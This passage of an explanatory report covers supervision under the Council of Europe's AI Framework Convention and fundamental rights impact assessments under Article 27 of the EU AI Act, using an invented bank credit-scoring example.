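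The method is still incomplete. The April edition lists materials on engaging affected people among the work for 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* shows a June working group on public procurement guidelines. The Council of Europe's *14th Plenary Meeting Report* (2025) records plans for a feasibility study on putting the method into practice, after experts outlined an online tool.

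Leslie and Klymchuk present HUDERIA as a way to put the treaty's commitments into practice, but the Council of Europe says it is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". HUDERIA's supporting materials also set no minimum standards. A completed HUDERIA assessment therefore does not prove that a Party has complied with Article 16.

### Who supervises the Parties

Most supervision takes place within each country. Under Article 26, a Party must set up or designate one or more mechanisms to oversee compliance, and ensure that they work independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. An existing data protection authority or human rights institution could do this. Paragraph 142 of the Explanatory Report also allows oversight functions within government bodies, provided they have enough distance from those they supervise. A Party may therefore have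 to provide less separation from government than a reader would expect from the words "independently and impartially".

At the international level, each Party must send its first report to the Conference of the Parties within two years. Article 24 sets no interval for later reports and does not require publication. The Conference is made up of the Parties' own representatives and will decide the format of the reports. Under Article 23, it can discuss problems, hold public hearings and make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. The recommendations are not binding, but according to the Explanatory Report, Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

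The Convention creates no court and no procedure for individual complaints. Under Article 29, Parties that disagree about the Convention must negotiate or choose another peaceful means. These arrangements are weaker than those of some other Council of Europe treaties. Under the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, for example, a group of independent experts examines each country and publishes its findings.

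The Conference can't begin work until the Convention enters into force. Until then, a steering committee on digital technologies, CDNET, looks after the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*.

### What a person can already obtain in Strasbourg

The older European Convention on Human Rights offers individuals a stronger route to redress. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found images of his protest online, identified him and arrested him in the metro days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of the demonstration.

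In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and, by using facial recognition, his right to private life. He had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, so the court held that using such intrusive technology was not "necessary in a democratic society". It awarded him €9,800 in damages, plus costs.

Glukhin had difficulty proving that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Strasbourg court accepted his account partly because the government did not deny it and nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly. Article 14 of the Convention addresses this problem by requiring records. That may be its most useful contribution for a future applicant, since the court can already decide whether the surveillance was lawful.

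People can use this route against any of the 46 Council of Europe member states, whether or not that state joins the Convention. They must normally try the national courts first. The complaint must be against a state, but it can concern the state's failure to protect someone from a company. Russia left the system in 2022, and the court could decide Glukhin's case only because the events happened before then. Russia no longer carries out the court's judgments, so he may never receive the money.

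People cannot use this route against the EU itself, which has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, or against the five signatories outside Europe. Of these five, Uruguay accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, people depend mainly on their national courts.

### What an outsider could check

A journalist, researcher or campaign group could ask the following about a Party:

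- Has it reviewed its existing laws against the risks of AI, and can it show what it found?
- Which body oversees compliance, and can that body demand documents, pay technical experts and criticise the government?
- For one important public system, did anyone record the risks and test the system before its first use, and has anyone updated the assessment since?
- What information does a person affected by that system receive, and has anyone used it to overturn a decision?
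- Has the government considered banning or suspending any use of AI, and did it give reasons for its conclusion?
- Did it report within two years, and does the report describe what authorities and companies now do, or only list laws that existed before?

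## Carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system, and to send the results to a public authority.

### Who must assess

The duty, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, applies to:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use AI for almost any of the sensitive purposes in Annex III of the AI Act;
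- anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

The town that wants to score benefit claimants would probably need a FRIA, because Annex III includes systems that authorities use to decide on benefits. The AI Act doesn't define "public services", but recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and justice as examples. A private hospital or school may therefore have to carry out an assessment too.

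Article 27 exempts systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, and most private employers. A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI, for example, uses a high-risk system but doesn't have to assess the effect on their rights. The duty also doesn't apply to car insurers, or to banks when they use AI only to detect financial fraud.

A system can also fall outside Article 27 because of how its provider classifies it. A clause known as the filter allows a provider to decide that a system for an Annex III purpose is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The filter does not apply to systems that profile people, so it shouldn't exempt credit scoring. For credit scoring, the definition of AI may matter more. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that some may read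 the definition as excluding simpler methods such as logistic regression. Banks have used logistic regression to score borrowers for decades, and it can also discriminate.

### When the duty starts

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. Its recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and the extra costs this would cause. The late standards are a weak reason for postponing Article 27, since they mainly concern providers. The lack of authorities is a stronger reason, because deployers have to notify them. The official template for the assessment wasn't ready either, and a draft appeared only in November 2026.

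Under the amended Article 111(2), systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus explains that the decisive date is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. Read literally, this means a bank could buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 and need no FRIA, provided the same product was on sale in 2026 and its design hasn't changed. The scope of the exemption will depend heavily on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

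A deployer must update the information during use when it "considers" that something has changed, so the deployer makes the initial judgement.

### The six required contents

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI system to decide on home loans. The numbers here are invented. In a year, 100,000 creditworthy people apply, of whom 10,000 belong to an ethnic minority. The system wrongly refuses 4% of the 90,000 majority applicants, or 3,600 people, and 7% of the minority applicants, or 700 people. If the error rate for minority applicants were also 4%, the system would wrongly refuse 400 of them, which is 300 fewer.

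| What Article 27(1) requires | What the bank could write |
|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | The system scores each application, and the bank refuses those below a cut-off |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their households, including 10,000 creditworthy minority applicants a year |
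| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information | Wrongful refusal, at 4% for the majority and 7% for the minority |
| (e) Human oversight | Trained loan officers review refusals close to the cut-off and can overturn them |
| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A manager responsible for the system, a complaints desk, and a gap between the groups at which the bank stops using it |

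The fourth entry is the hardest to complete because a bank doesn't normally learn whether a person it refused would have repaid the loan. To estimate wrongful refusals, it could lend to a random sample of people whom the system would reject, or have experts review a sample of files. The provider may have test results, but they may come from another country with different borrowers.

The bank also needs to know who belongs to the minority, which is sensitive information under data protection law. The AI Omnibus's new Article 4a lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, with safeguards such as strict access controls and later deletion. However, it expressly does not require deployers to look for bias. A bank that never compared the groups could report a single error rate of 4.3%, and a reader of its assessment would not see the problem.

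### Reusing earlier work, and notifying the authority

In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment that the provider made. It will often have a data protection impact assessment too, which EU law has required since 2018 when processing personal data is likely to be high-risk. Under the 2024 wording of Article 27(4), reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the FRIA "shall complement" that assessment where the two overlap. Under the new wording, the deployer may copy the relevant parts into the FRIA or refer to them. This makes it clearer that the FRIA must cover all six points, although some of the content can be in another document.

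Reusing an earlier assessment saves work only where it dealt with the right in question. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that an advisory note published by the Commission's research department concludes that data protection assessments in practice pay little attention to other rights. The bank's existing assessment may explain how it secures applicants' income data without considering whether the system treats minorities equally.

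The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority by submitting a completed template, but doesn't have to wait for approval. For a bank, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. The AI Act sets a maximum fine for breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26, which for larger companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sets no such maximum for breaches of Article 27, so in most cases each member state decides the penalty for failing to carry out an assessment.

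The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees parts of the AI Act, published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft contains questions that follow the six points of Article 27(1). An accompanying draft notice explains which deployers must carry out an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

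### Rating the risk to each right

Article 27 requires deployers to describe the risks but not to rate them. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* that deployers need a rating anyway, because without one they can't choose measures that match the risk or show afterwards that the measures reduced it.

The lead author, a law professor in Turin, also wrote the advisory note from the Commission's research department, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). The note is for researchers who apply for EU funding and "does not constitute official EU guidance". But Mantelero presents its method as aligned with the AI Act, and a bank could also use it.

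The assessor rates the risk to each right separately. Likelihood depends on the probability of harm and the number of people exposed to it, and severity depends on how serious the harm is and how much effort it would take to undo. Each is rated low, medium, high or very high, and the two ratings together give the level of risk to that right. The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates the risk that remains.

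The method has no overall score because a low impact on one right does not offset a high impact on another. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression. These should not be averaged into a medium overall impact.

For the bank, the likelihood of discrimination seems high, because its own figures already show a higher error rate for minority applicants and all 10,000 of them face it. The severity is also high, since the bank can reverse a refusal but can't recover a house that someone else has bought in the meantime. The risk to equal treatment is therefore high. The bank might rate the risk to consumer protection as medium, and the risk to personal data as low if it uses only well-secured data that it already needs for lending. Averaging the three ratings would give a medium risk and make the discrimination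 look less urgent than it is.

Now suppose the review by loan officers reduces the error rates to 3.5% and 5%. The system and its reviewers together wrongly refuse 3,150 majority applicants and 500 minority applicants, and the excess in the minority group falls from 300 to 150. The bank might lower its rating for equal treatment to medium. Another assessor could reasonably keep it at high, since minority applicants are still over 40% more likely to be wrongly refused. As with HUDERIA, the result depends on judgement, even with four levels to choose from.

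### Whether rights can be rated at all

Some human rights lawyers object to rating risks to rights at all. Companies manage risks by reducing them to a level they can accept, but the law doesn't allow discrimination just because the amount is small. The bank's new rating of medium doesn't establish whether the remaining gap is lawful. EU law on ethnic discrimination requires the bank to show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If another system predicted repayment equally well without the gap, the bank would struggle to justify its choice, whatever rating it had given.

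To prevent this confusion, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asks for benchmarks grounded in human rights standards and for guidance stating that the main purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations.

Defenders of rating have good arguments for using it to set priorities, but these don't make a rating a legal test. They can reply that the law also considers degree, since the proportionality test weighs how serious an interference is and how many people it affects. An organisation with limited staff also has to decide which problem to tackle first, and rating each right separately prevents the crudest trade-offs between rights. An assessment needs both a way to set priorities and a legal test, though Article 27 doesn't expressly require either.

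### How the duty became narrower

Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act nor the member states' negotiating position of December 2022 included a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission's proposal placed most duties on providers, who must manage risks before they sell a system but can't foresee every setting in which a customer will use it. The European Parliament added the assessment in June 2023, in a much broader form than the one that became law a year later.

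| | Parliament's version, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems, except for critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| Check against the law | The deployer verifies that its use complies with fundamental rights law | No express check |
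| Affected people | The deployer involves their representatives as far as possible and allows six weeks for replies, with an exception for small firms | Recital 96 encourages consultation |
| Publication | A summary from public authorities and the largest platforms | A summary from public authorities, but not for policing, migration and asylum |
| No plan to reduce the risks | The deployer must not use the system | No rule in Article 27 |

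The AI Omnibus changed the date and the rules on reuse, but none of these points.

### What rights groups and businesses object to

Rights groups' complaints are mostly about what the final text left out. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises the article's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". CECU (2025) calls for assessments that involve affected people, produce public results and can halt a deployment.

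The complaint about scope is strongest for employment. Losing a job because of a faulty ranking can hurt as much as losing a loan, yet private employers are exempt regardless of their size or how many people apply. They have other duties, such as informing workers about high-risk systems and often carrying out a data protection assessment. But neither of these duties requires them to consider all the rights at stake, and the EU relies on the AI Act to apply the Convention to companies.

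The law firm Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* confirms that deployers of public-sector systems are encouraged, not required, to consult affected groups and independent experts. A six-week consultation for every system would be a heavy burden for a small town. For the bank, which handles 100,000 applications a year, a few meetings with borrowers' and minority groups would cost little and might reveal problems that its data doesn't show, such as applicants who give up because they don't understand how to complain. A duty to consult that grew with the number of people affected would have answered much of the objection about cost.

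The bank doesn't have to publish anything, so a refused applicant will probably never see its assessment. The amended Article 77 partly makes up for this by letting public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights obtain the documents they need through the market surveillance authority. An applicant could complain to such a body, but she would first have to suspect discrimination.

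The groups' point about stopping is correct for Article 27 but less so for the AI Act as a whole. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, to fundamental rights. Equality law may also prohibit the bank's use of the system. The missing rule would still have been useful because it would have required a decision before anyone was harmed. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is a practical attempt to fill this gap. It warns deployers against treating the assessment as a checklist, and its five-phase method makes the assessment part of the decision whether to use the system.

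Businesses object mainly to cost and duplication. The recitals of the AI Omnibus describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", though they attribute this to the delays and not to Article 27 in particular. Duplication is a problem for a bank that already documents its credit models for supervisors and its data use for privacy regulators. Cross-references should reduce it, but much paperwork may remain. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a network of Catalan data protection officers, is designed to combine the two assessments and runs to 64 pages.

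Several of the people FRA interviewed expected the AI Act to help them build better systems and to make competition between providers fairer.

### How organisations assess rights in practice

FRA's interviews also show how little experience organisations have. The agency spoke to providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also held a few focus groups and interviews with people whom AI systems in these areas may affect.

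None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* summarises FRA's conclusion that self-assessments are often insufficient, because organisations lack knowledge and may do only the minimum.

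The study had too few interviews to show how common these weaknesses are across Europe. It also took place before any organisation had to carry out a FRIA, and it didn't cover banks or insurers, which may have more experience testing their models. Still, it would be surprising if every interviewee lacked a method that was in wide use elsewhere.

The best-documented trial comes from Catalonia, where the data protection authority, APDCAT, developed the model that Mantelero and colleagues describe. Mantelero's co-authors include staff of CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, and of a town council. APDCAT presented the model in January 2025 with four real cases and has since counted five. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), Mantelero's university reported that the cases showed how to streamline the procedure by avoiding long checklists. In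 October 2026, APDCAT released free software that guides users from describing the system to assessing the risk that remains after their mitigation measures.

The cases show that organisations can complete such an assessment with expert help. But the method's designers also tested it, and finishing an assessment is a modest measure of success. A stronger trial would compare two separate teams' ratings of the same system, then check a year later whether fewer people had suffered harm.

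The AI Office is preparing a trial of its own draft template. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, and those selected will apply the template to one of their systems.
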